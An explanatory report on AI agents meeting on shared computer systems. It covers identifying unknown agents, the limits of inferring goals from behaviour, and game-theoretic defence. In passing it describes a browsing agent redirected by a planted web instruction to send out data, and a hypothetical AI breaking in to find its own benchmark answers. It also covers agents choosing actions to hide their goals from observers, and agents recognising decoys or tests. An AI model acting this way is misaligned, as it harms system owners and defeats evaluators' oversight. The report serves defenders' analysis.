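# AI attackers, AI defenders and unidentified AI systems on shared infrastructure

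## Attackers, defenders and third parties on shared systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, operates other software. Companies use agents to write code, update customer records and answer enquiries. Intruders use them to break into networks, and security teams use them to look for intruders. Since many organisations rent computing and storage from shared services, agents with different owners can end up working on the same machine, with conflicting aims or aims that nobody else there knows. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from July 2026 in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, contained an agent's attack before anyone had connected it to OpenAI.

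### How an agent works

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out, observes the result and plans again. A chatbot that returns one answer to one prompt does not meet this definition. The model only produces output. The harness, the software around the model, turns that output into commands, runs them and passes the results back to the model for the next round.

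Suppose someone asks an agent why a website is slow. The model proposes listing the running programs, and the harness runs the command and returns the list. The model then picks out a program that uses too much memory and proposes restarting it. Nobody scripted these steps, and the same request could lead to different ones on another server.

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it. The model provider is the company that hosts the model and logs the harness's calls to it. Words such as "plan" and "goal" are shorthand here. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that one would associate with planning if a person had produced it, and imply nothing about understanding or intent.

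What an agent can do on a shared system depends on its tools and permissions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It included only systems that could write to a computer and make at least three tool calls on their own. Some of these edit files and run terminal commands. Browser agents click, type and move between pages, and many business agents change records in customer databases. A command-line agent with a password to a server can do much of what a human administrator does there, including reading files, stopping programs, copying data out and deleting things.

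*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on agents that do security work. An attacking agent surveys a target, chooses tools, reads their output and adapts when an attempt fails. A defending agent works from telemetry, meaning the logs, alerts and network traffic records that show what has happened on the defender's systems. The attacking work in the survey includes penetration testing, where a system's owner asks for the attack in order to find weak points, so an agent's actions alone do not show which side it is on.

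### Why agents of different owners meet

Early agents often ran inside a single application. According to *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), the application's owner controlled the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and so knew which components to trust. When agents work across organisations, nobody controls all of these. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum common rules that bind any two interacting agents. One organisation may govern both agents, several may have agreed on shared rules, or there may be no common rules. Without common rules, an operator cannot assume that another agent's incentives are compatible with its own. The operator may not know whom the other agent works for, or even whether it is an AI.

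Agents seldom meet by design. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that few organisations built systems of deliberately connected agents. Most encounters happen because agents use the same files, accounts or software. Two employees' agents at one company may edit the same document or codebase. A customer's cloud account may be open to contractors, monitoring tools and automated jobs as well as the customer's own staff. A package repository is a public store of ready-made software components, and anyone who alters a popular component there can affect machines they have never logged in to.

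Similar stores now exist for the tools that agents use. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute showing that the share of tool servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent that uses a tool from one of these stores is increasingly likely to run software that another agent wrote.

Traffic figures show that agents are multiplying on public websites, but they give little idea of how often agents encounter each other inside a private server. Fortune (2026) reports that, by the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security's count, traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year. The base was very small. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), which covers the same HUMAN Security report, notes that agents still made up a tiny percentage of traffic in 2025, and that over 95% of AI-driven traffic involved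 retail, media or travel. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) announces that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and calls this agent traffic, but the count includes every crawler and script.

### Three roles, and the kinds of third party

"Attacker", "defender" and "third party" describe a relation to a particular system. On that system, the defender acts for the owner, and the attacker acts without the owner's authority and against the owner's interest. Any other system present there is a third party, whether or not anyone has identified it.

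The roles can change from one machine to the next. A defending agent that followed an intruder back to a rented server and disabled it would itself be an intruder on that server, which might belong to a blameless hosting company. In an earlier report with the Alan Turing Institute, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, limited its concept of autonomous cyber defence to actions inside the defended network, excluding offensive operations beyond it.

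An agent's access to a system does not establish whether it is an attacker, a defender or a third party. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent can keep to the files, credentials and network destinations its operator has opened to it and still exceed the legal authority the operator gave it. A valid password in a log shows only that whoever used it had access.

The most ordinary third party is a user's agent doing a routine task, such as a coding assistant that a developer has asked to update a program. An authorised tester looks far more like an attacker, because someone in the owner's organisation has asked it to break in, possibly without telling the security team. A second intruder has no permission and is another attacker from the owner's point of view, but it serves neither side of the existing conflict and may have as much reason as the defender to want the first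 attacker gone.

An agent can also be misdirected and cause harm that its operator does not intend. Chocron and colleagues distinguish intended harm from harm that arises because the agent misreads its goal, the operator sets the task up badly, or something the agent reads redirects it. Their examples include a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests, and a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted in a web page and starts sending data out. Either could look like an attack to the affected company, but calling the operator might be enough to stop it.

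The category of agents with unknown operators differs from the others because it describes the defender's knowledge more than the agents themselves. Further investigation may show that such an agent is a tester, a rival intruder or someone's coding assistant that has ended up on the wrong system.

### Five questions about an unidentified system

Identifying something unknown on a network involves at least five separate questions: whether an agent is acting at all, whether there is one agent or many, which model drives it, who operates it, and what it is trying to do. Different organisations hold the records that could answer these questions, and answering one often leaves the others open.

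A person, a simple script and an agent can all issue the same command, so the best evidence that an agent is acting is a declaration that others can check. Software that requests a web page normally sends a short text naming itself. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents they studied publish stable versions of this text together with their network addresses, while six send text resembling that of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs each request cryptographically, so a website can identify the product by checking the signature against a published key. Because the other 29 products do not sign, a missing signature is very little evidence that a request did not come from an agent.

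A honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract and record intruders, can supply evidence about a visitor that does not declare what it is. Because the honeypot handles no legitimate work, the defender can study the visitor's pace and reactions without having to separate them from ordinary activity.

It can be hard to tell how many AI actors are on a shared system. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) notes that several agents may share one device, while one agent may use several devices, sessions and connections at once. A count of addresses or logins can therefore be too high or too low. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheaper agents. The household's network is then found to have been using a defence contractor's network without permission,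 and it is unclear how many actors were involved.

Their answer is that, for the purpose of deterring bad conduct, copies that share a goal should be grouped together and copies with separate goals should not. The harness's own log could show how many copies it launched, but not whether they still shared a goal. Outsiders may also see a large number of agents that are run by far fewer people. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

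To learn which model an agent is running on, an investigator would want the model provider's logs or the harness's configuration. The name an agent gives is weak evidence, since an operator can instruct a model to introduce itself as another. Even the correct name leaves many candidates, because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and nine of the 30 let the customer choose between providers. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, on their own hardware, and then no outside company has a log. Many operators instead rent open-weight models from hosting firms, and Chocron and colleagues note that those calls do pass through an account.

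The operator's identity is what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, the link from an AI's actions to a human principal. The natural record of this link is the customer account, but the model provider holds it, so it is hard for the victim of an intrusion to connect the traces they have to an account. *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises proposals to make that connection easier, including agent identifiers, activity logs, and login credentials that carry details of both the agent and its user. These schemes cover only those who join. Reid and colleagues observe that commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but an agent that someone hosts at home has no comparable issuer. Investigators may also have to trace an action back through several agents, since one agent can assign work to another.

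Analysts have long relied on technique profiles, which describe an attacker's usual methods and tools, to recognise known human attackers. When the attacker is an AI agent, some of those methods and tools may come from the model or the harness, which many unrelated operators share.

Finding the operator does not establish what the agent was trying to do. The closest records of its aim are the operator's instructions and the harness's transcript of what the model wrote between actions. Ten of the 30 agents in the index compiled by Staufer and colleagues provide detailed traces with visible reasoning, but a trace shown to an agent's user is not necessarily available to the owner of a server on which the agent acts. The operator can also be wrong about the agent's aim. Arbel and colleagues describe an agent's goals as a mixture of its training, its provider's and user's instructions and its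 surroundings, and say that no human knows the mixture exactly. They add that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one.

### One deleted file

Take an invented case. A small firm rents a server. An attacking agent has got in and left a script that copies customer records to an outside address every hour. The firm's defending agent has found the script and left it in place for now, supplying it with false records in order to see where they go. Both agents have full control of the machine. During the night a third system logs in through a shared maintenance account, and the telemetry gains one line:

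`03:14:07 user=maint action=delete path=/srv/jobs/sync.sh result=ok`

The deletion could be sabotage. A second intruder that wanted the server to itself would remove a rival's tool, and an accomplice of the first attacker that had noticed the false records might delete the script to stop the defender from watching. It could equally be clean-up. A tester may have taken the script for a leftover from last week's exercise, or the hosting company may run its own defending agent that removes any malicious files it finds. The CSET report quotes a NATO research group's vision of agents that would "destroy or degrade the enemy malware". The deletion could also be an accident, if a developer's coding agent was told to free some disk space and deleted a script that looked unused.

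The line contains a time, an account, a file and an outcome, and it would be the same under each of these explanations. Because several parties share the account, the line does not even show whether a person or an agent logged in.

More telemetry would help up to a point. If forty other old files disappeared in the same minute, disk-clearing would be the more likely explanation, unless an intruder deleted them as cover. A work order for a test that night would point to the tester, provided the tester was using the account. The operator's instruction to the third system would be better evidence than either, but it is probably stored on a computer that belongs to someone else.

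Reid and colleagues advise anyone in an open environment to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not establish which explanation is true, and the defender can no longer see where the records were going. Locking the maintenance account would stop a second intruder, but it would also shut out the hosting company's defender, or the developer who could have explained what happened.

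## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a system's goal

Even with a complete record of everything the third system ever did, the firm in the invented case could not determine the system's goal without also assuming something about how it chooses its actions. Machine-learning researchers have known since the late 1990s that this is true of an idealised version of the problem.

The idealised version of the problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the program takes an action in one state and ends up in another, and a reward function assigns a number to that step. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward on average. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the policy and tries to work out the reward function. Ng and Russell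 set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

A reward function is a crude stand-in for the goal of a language-model agent, which follows written instructions and need not maximise any number. But the idealised observer sees the agent's whole policy and knows that the agent is good at achieving its goal. If the goal is still ambiguous to that observer, it is unlikely to be clear to a defender who has only a server log.

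### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

If the reward is zero at every step, all policies score the same, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. An intruder with this reward would be consistent with any log. Ng and Russell use the word "degeneracy" for the large set of reward functions that make the same behaviour optimal. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it adds no evidence about which reward function is the true one.

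Less trivial alternatives exist too. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding a term F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. This works because, with discounting, the amount added when the agent enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves, so the total added depends only on where the agent started.

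A hypothetical intruder has γ set to 1, so later rewards count in full. It can log off at once or break into a password store, which takes effort worth 1. From the store, it can log off or use the passwords to copy a customer file, which ends the visit. Φ is 6 at the password store and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Reward A | Added term | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log off at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
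| Break into the password store | −1 | +6 | 5 |
| Copy the customer file and leave | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Leave the password store without the file | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Going all the way to the file earns 9 in total under both rewards. Stealing the passwords and leaving earns −1 under both, and logging off at once earns 0. An intruder with reward A therefore behaves exactly like one with reward B. But anyone who read only the last column would conclude that the passwords were the main target. Setting Φ to 60 at the password store would make the passwords look even more valuable without changing the intruder's best course of action.

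Not every added bonus is harmless in this way. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the same paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 at its destination. If a designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction but subtracts nothing extra for moves back, one move forward and one move back earn 1 point in total, so the bicycle does best by never arriving. In an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a learning agent behaved this way, riding in circles around its starting point. So behaviour does rule out some rewards. An observer who sees the bicycle ride straight to its destination can rule out the reward that includes this bonus.

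Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards fit the data for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each. They call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a group but no further. The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. An observer who only wants to copy the agent's behaviour in the same environment can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the agent's, since all of them lead to the same behaviour.

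Two agents with different goals can behave identically in one environment but may behave differently when it changes. Suppose an intruder's login attempt is equally likely to reach server A or server B. An agent that values A at 10 and B at 0 expects 5 from the attempt, as does an agent with the reverse values, so the two behave identically. If the firm then rearranges its network so that the attempt always reaches A, it is worth 10 to the first agent and 0 to the second.

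Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, the rewards that fitted the old behaviour can imply any values at all wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment. An optimal agent's behaviour also puts only loose limits on what it would find rewarding in parts of an environment it never visits. Defenders usually face this uncertainty, because they mostly want to know what an intruder will do on the next machine.

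### Goals, skill and beliefs

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They write about humans, but their argument applies to anything that makes mistakes. In their model, behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases, and the observer sees only the policy.

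If nothing is known about how an agent plans, any reward can explain any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward. More realistic pairs of planner and reward create the same problem for the deleted script. A capable agent that wanted to blind the defender would delete it, and so would a careless agent that wanted disk space and did not check what the script was for. Whether the deletion was sabotage or an accident depends partly on the agent's competence, which the defender does not know either.

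Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify a system's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward, by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. They find several absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be. One combines a planner that always performs the observed behaviour with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. These pairs take hardly more code than the behaviour itself, and no pair that generates the behaviour can be much shorter.

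Favouring the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour does not even separate a goal from its opposite. Any sensible pair of planner and reward has a counterpart in which the reward is negated and the planner pursues the negative of whatever reward it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the counterpart produces the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer.

The result holds only for programming languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable, because program length depends on the language. They also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the agent's particular errors.

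No analyst would propose that an intruder wants the reverse of everything it does. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people routinely judge each other's aims and often reach the same verdict. They attribute this to shared assumptions about what roughly sensible behaviour looks like, which people did not get from observation alone. It is less clear which assumptions to bring to an AI agent that may manage a hard task and then fail at an easy one.

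*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that actions depend on both what an agent wants and what it believes, and that researchers studying AI systems are often unsure of both. An agent that copies a file named "customers" may want customer data, or it may want something quite different and be wrong about what the file contains. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's internal picture of its environment as only partly revealed by its behaviour, and examines what range of actions this leaves possible in new circumstances.

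"The model's goal" may also be the wrong thing to look for. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on scheming AI for describing models as having beliefs and preferences when the findings do not support it, and notes that one model can play many roles depending on its prompt. It is probably more useful for a defender to identify the agent's aim in a particular run, which a different instruction could have changed.

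### Why early steps are the least informative

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. Similarly, a thief, a saboteur and an authorised tester all need access to a server, then usually passwords or other credentials, and often persistence, meaning a way back in after a restart or a password change. These steps tend to come early in an intrusion, so a defender who catches an intruder quickly may have seen nothing else.

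Researchers in plan recognition, or goal recognition, study how to infer a goal from an incomplete list of actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of the problem, which it traces to Ramírez and Geffner. The observer starts with a description of the possible actions, the initial state and a finite list of candidate goals, then sees some of the agent's actions in order, with gaps. Ramírez and Geffner's method checks, for each candidate goal, whether those actions fit an optimal plan for reaching it.

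Pereira and colleagues developed a faster method that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. A goal's score is the fraction of its landmarks that the observer has seen. Suppose theft and an authorised test have four landmarks each and share two of them, getting in and collecting passwords. After those two actions, both goals score 2/4. If the agent then copies customer records in bulk, which only theft requires, theft's score rises to 3/4 and the test's stays at 2/4.

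Gusmão and colleagues compared this method with four language models on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks and moving packages. Each problem had about 14 candidate goals on average. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal, even if it also named others.

| Method | Correct with 10% of actions seen | Correct with all actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.76% | 98.77% |
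| GPT-5.4 | 47.32% | 78.53% |
| GPT-4o | 44.29% | 44.79% |

GPT-5.4 looks better in the 10% column than it should, because it named 4.6 goals per answer on average while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o did no better with the full record than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues think GPT-4o relied on general knowledge of what such tasks are usually for and did not update on the evidence. That would be a flaw in a model that a security team used to interpret logs.

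The visible actions in that experiment came from anywhere in the plan, so the 10% column measures sparse evidence more than early evidence. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports accuracy by how much of an agent's path the observer has seen. Its main model, which represents the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, named the right goal 13.89% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36.32% after half, and 55.56% even after the whole path.

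In some ways, goals are harder to infer in intrusions than in the planning puzzles. Gusmão and colleagues assume that the true goal is on the list and that every recorded action really happened, but an intruder with control of a server may be able to edit its logs. The intruder may also choose its actions with an observer in mind. Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina have studied this as deceptive planning, in which an agent picks a route that hides its destination. It can stick to steps that many goals share for as long as possible, or take steps towards a false goal. In the landmark example, a thief could begin by writing up the server's weak points as a tester would. The test would then score 3/4 and the theft 2/4. The thief would give itself away when it eventually copied the records, but it would already have them by then.

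### A worked example with three suspects

A recogniser can also weigh candidate goals by probability. In an example with invented numbers, a defender finds an unidentified agent on a company's server and considers three explanations. The agent may be stealing data to sell, it may be an authorised tester, or it may be an AI system being evaluated elsewhere that has broken in to look for the answers to its own test. The defender gives theft a probability of 0.70, the authorised tester 0.25 and the cheating system 0.05.

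Bayes' rule revises these figures by multiplying each probability by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

First the agent harvests credentials. The defender judges that the agent would do this with probability 0.8 under each of the three explanations. Multiplying each explanation's probability by 0.8 and rescaling gives back the original probabilities. The theft was good evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't help the defender tell which explanation is correct.

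Next, the agent searches for the files of one benchmark (a standard set of test problems for AI models) and ignores a database that would sell for a good price. The defender thinks a thief or a tester would do this only 2% of the time, while a system cheating on that benchmark would do it 60% of the time.

| Explanation | Before | After credential harvesting | Likelihood of the search | Product | After the search |
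|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.29 |
| System cheating on a test | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.61 |
| Authorised tester | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

One distinctive action has made the explanation that was least likely the most likely. This result is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it, and theft still has a 29% probability, which may well be high enough to affect the response.

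Suppose the defender had never thought of the cheating system. Rescaling the probabilities of the other two explanations gives 0.74 for theft and 0.26 for the tester. The search was equally unlikely under both, so seeing it does not change these figures. Further evidence cannot bring in the true explanation either, because an explanation missing from the list has in effect a probability of zero, which remains zero when multiplied by any likelihood.

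The search had only a 2% chance under every explanation on the list, which is a warning that the list may be incomplete. The final probabilities don't show this, so the defender has to check for it separately. Adding an entry for "something else" is of limited help, because its final probability depends on the defender's guess about how likely it was to produce such a search. If the entry starts at 0.05, a guess of 10% raises it to 0.21 and a guess of 60% raises it to 0.61. The defender has no good way to choose between these guesses until somebody says what the "something else" might be.

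*Position* (2026), a paper on the standards of evidence in research on misaligned AI, includes a checklist for researchers to list two to five other explanations for the behaviour they report, such as following instructions, role-play or confusion. Making such a list would also help a defender in the position Hugging Face was in during July 2026, though the list might still omit the right explanation.

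### Recovering a task from an agent's traffic

Agents' actions can still reveal a good deal about what someone asked them to do. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that answer a question by searching the web. In the study, an observer on the network, positioned like an internet provider, sees which domains the agent visits, in what order and when, and how large the messages are, but not the page contents or prompts.

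The observer first writes its own prompts, runs a research agent on them and records the traffic. It uses these records to train or instruct a language model to reconstruct a prompt from its traffic, then applies the model to a stranger's traffic. A single question sends such an agent to between 70 and 140 domains, so each record contains many clues. By the researchers' own measure, the attack recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. This figure is a score for how similar the reconstructed prompts were to the originals, not the share of prompts the observer got right. With records from several sessions, the attack also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits of the user. It remained effective when 40% of the record was missing.

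This is encouraging for defenders, but the conditions favoured the observer. Research agents have no reason to disguise their browsing, and the observer could collect examples from agents that do the same sort of job. Knowing an agent's task also does not reveal the purpose behind it. A student and a criminal who ask the same question about ransomware may send their agents to much the same websites.

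### Ways to narrow the possibilities

The results on ambiguity mostly concern an agent watched in one fixed environment, and watching it in others can reduce the ambiguity. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's summary of Amin and Singh (2016), part of the ambiguity in rewards is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change an agent's preferences. The rest disappears if the observer can watch optimal behaviour in a set of environments that covers every way actions might have consequences. No defender can arrange that, but even one change to the environment may settle a particular question, as it did when the login attempt began to lead only to server A.

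Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that the observer needs less information if the agent's behaviour is random in a particular way, called entropy regularisation, so that it favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one. It is then enough to see the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. A defender cannot change how much an intruder values future rewards, so in practice it can only vary the environment.

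A defender can change what the intruder encounters. In one comparison in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), three agents were practically impossible to tell apart in the original scenario, but one altered scenario was enough to distinguish them. In the worked example, the defender might put a fake benchmark answer file next to a fake customer list, make both equally easy to reach, and see which one the agent opens. An agent trying to steal customer data would probably open the list.

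It might also leave the list alone because the list looked like bait. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this problem for AI evaluations. When an agent can tell that it is being tested and the observer has limited time with it, the assumptions the observer needs to identify its objective no longer hold. A decoy therefore works best on an agent that does not recognise it, and the defender may not know whether this agent did.

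The other way to narrow the set is to assume something about competence. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions about the planner and the reward would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. For AI agents, a defender could base some of those assumptions on measurements. It could run the intruder's model and harness on a copy of the server, choose the instructions, and see what mistakes the agent made. If the agent often deleted useful scripts when told to free disk space, it would be more plausible that the missing script was deleted by accident. But the defender would first have to identify the model and harness.

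Whoever runs a model can also examine its internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes small classifiers that use this activity to predict an agent's moves in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best classifier predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time, against 25% by chance. The best result for the next five moves in sequence was 7.3%, which is far above chance but not much use for forecasting. The owner of a server that an agent has broken into would normally have no access to the agent's internal activity.

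## Game theory of attack and defence against an unidentified opponent

A defender usually has to respond before it knows what an intruder is or wants. Game theory studies decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Its models can help a defender decide how often to clean a system that an attacker may have taken over, and when to punish a suspect who may be innocent.

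### FlipIt

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which two players secretly take control of the same resource from each other, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Neither player can see the other's moves. A player takes control by making a move, and only then learns whether the other player had control. Each move takes points off the player's score. A defender might move by resetting a password or reinstalling a server's software from scratch, and an attacker moves by breaking in again.

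Both players want to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible while making few moves. In the simplest version, each presses at regular intervals after a random start. Suppose the defender moves *a* times a day and the attacker moves *b* times, where *b* is no greater than *a*. The gap between two of the defender's moves is 1/*a* of a day. The attacker moves during any given gap with probability *b*/*a*, and since that move is equally likely to come at any point in the gap, it gives the attacker half the gap on average. The attacker therefore holds the resource for *b*/(2*a*) of the time, and the defender's payoff is

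1 − *b*/(2*a*) − *ka*

where *k* is the cost of one of the defender's moves, measured in days of control. With two resets and one break-in a day, the defender holds the server for 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of the time. If each reset costs as much as losing control for an hour, the two resets reduce the payoff to about 67%.

Breaking in uses up the attacker's resources too. Suppose the resources for each break-in are worth six hours of control to the attacker. When the defender resets every twelve hours, a break-in gains six hours on average, so the attacker only breaks even. By the formulas of van Dijk and colleagues, the game is in equilibrium when the defender resets twice a day and the attacker breaks in once every three days. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own rate. If the defender resets any more often, the attacker does best to give up. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise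 defenders to reduce the resources each reset takes, for example by running servers as virtual machines, which they can rebuild from a clean copy.

If resets are regular, an attacker that learns the schedule can break in again just after each one. Someone using a stolen password can learn the schedule easily, since the password stops working after a reset. The defender can prevent this by drawing the intervals at random from an exponential distribution, so that the time of the last reset doesn't help predict the next.

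A defender can use FlipIt without knowing who the attacker is. Reinstalling a server removes an intruder's software whether the intruder is a thief, a saboteur or a stray coding assistant, and the best schedule for reinstalling depends only on rates and costs. But the payoffs assume that the attacker wants to stay in control, which Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish from a one-time mission. An intruder that only wants to copy one file may finish long before the next reinstall.

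### A third player

If a third party could also take the resource, the flashing light would show only that somebody else had been in control. Researchers extending FlipIt to three players have mostly added an insider, a person with legitimate access who affects the contest without taking control. *Stealthy attacks meets insider threats* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) proposes a game in which the insider can sell information to the attacker. The defender chooses its strategy first, and the other two respond to it. The insider always leaves the defender worse off.

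*Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, describes a later game in which the insider can help either side. The attacker learns of each password reset only after a random delay, which the insider can shorten in return for payment. The insider also has a share in the organisation's revenue, so it may prefer to lengthen the delay by putting extra effort into defence. Feng and colleagues solve the game for a defender that does not know the insider exists. Even then, an insider with a large enough stake and low enough costs can delay the attacker so much that attacking is no longer worthwhile. A defender that shut out every party it could not identify might therefore shut out one that was helping it.

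### Opponents of unknown type

In a Bayesian game, players may be unsure of each other's types, meaning their motives or abilities. Each player assigns probabilities to the others' possible types and chooses the move with the best average result. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) applies this to FlipIt with an insider who may be malicious (stealing for their own benefit), corrupt (paid by the attacker to steal) or inadvertent (leaking data without realising it).

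The defender in this game chooses one reset rate based on the probabilities of the three insider types, so it does not have to find out which insider it faces or change its defence whenever its best guess changes. That would suit a defender watching an unidentified agent, but the model's equilibrium has a single level of theft for all three types, whereas a real insider would usually know whether the attacker was paying it and act accordingly. The insider also cannot take over the resource, so the model does not cover a rival intruder.

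A player can also update its beliefs during a game, because its opponent's moves reveal something about the opponent's type. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, model a long contest between a stealthy attacker and a defender as a multistage game in which each side has private information. The attacker can learn from the defender's moves too. Van Dijk and colleagues observe that defenders try to hide that they have noticed an intrusion, since the attacker could then change its strategy and become hard to detect again.

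An opponent that expects others to read its moves can choose them for the impression they make. Suppose a security team leaves alone any agent that files a work order before it scans a server. If filing a false order lowers an intruder's payoff by 1 and being left alone raises it by 5, the intruder will file one, and the orders will no longer distinguish testers from intruders. The team could then confirm each order by telephone with a manager it knows. If getting past that check would lower the intruder's payoff by 6, the intruder would do better not to file an order, and a confirmed order would again be good evidence that the agent is a tester.

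### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

A defender can try to prevent attacks by threatening to punish them. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees an imperfect signal, such as the location of the servers used or the style of the code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The defender can miss an attack, see one that did not happen or blame the wrong party.

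All three mistakes have happened. When the Stuxnet worm was damaging centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the intruders were testers hired by the party's Michigan branch. Baliga and colleagues cite the 2016 theft of the committee's files as an example of blaming the wrong attacker. They say the theft was first attributed to a lone Romanian hacker, and American authorities later determined that Russian security agencies had been posing as him.

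The main result is that potential attackers influence one another even if they have no contact. Suppose a company suspects two groups, and one of them begins to attack more often. The company becomes more inclined to blame that group for any intrusion and less inclined to blame the other. The second group is then less likely to be punished, so it attacks more too. Baliga and colleagues use this to criticise American plans to concentrate on China and Russia, because neglecting the other suspects encourages them to attack, and their attacks make China and Russia look less suspect.

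### Better attribution can backfire

Baliga and colleagues show that only some improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, because the defender can be more confident that an apparent attack is real. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can correctly identify who made the newly detected ones, or if detection improves equally for every attacker without changing how well the defender identifies them.

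Missing an attack can be better for the defender than detecting it without enough evidence to punish the attacker. The attacker escapes punishment either way, but detecting the attack also makes the defender less sure who is behind similar attacks.

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and an attack that looks Saudi is always Saudi. Iran then learns to detect the attacks it was missing, but they look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough to punish Saudi-looking attacks, so Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Some of those attacks look Israeli, and Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is really Israeli ends up at 67%, down from 76%. Iran stops retaliating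 altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can.

Pursuing too much certainty can also backfire. In a second example, the United States sometimes retaliates after attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. An apparent attack without the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the probability that the United States retaliates after one falls from 67% to 33%, and the probability that North Korea attacks rises from 25% to 33%.

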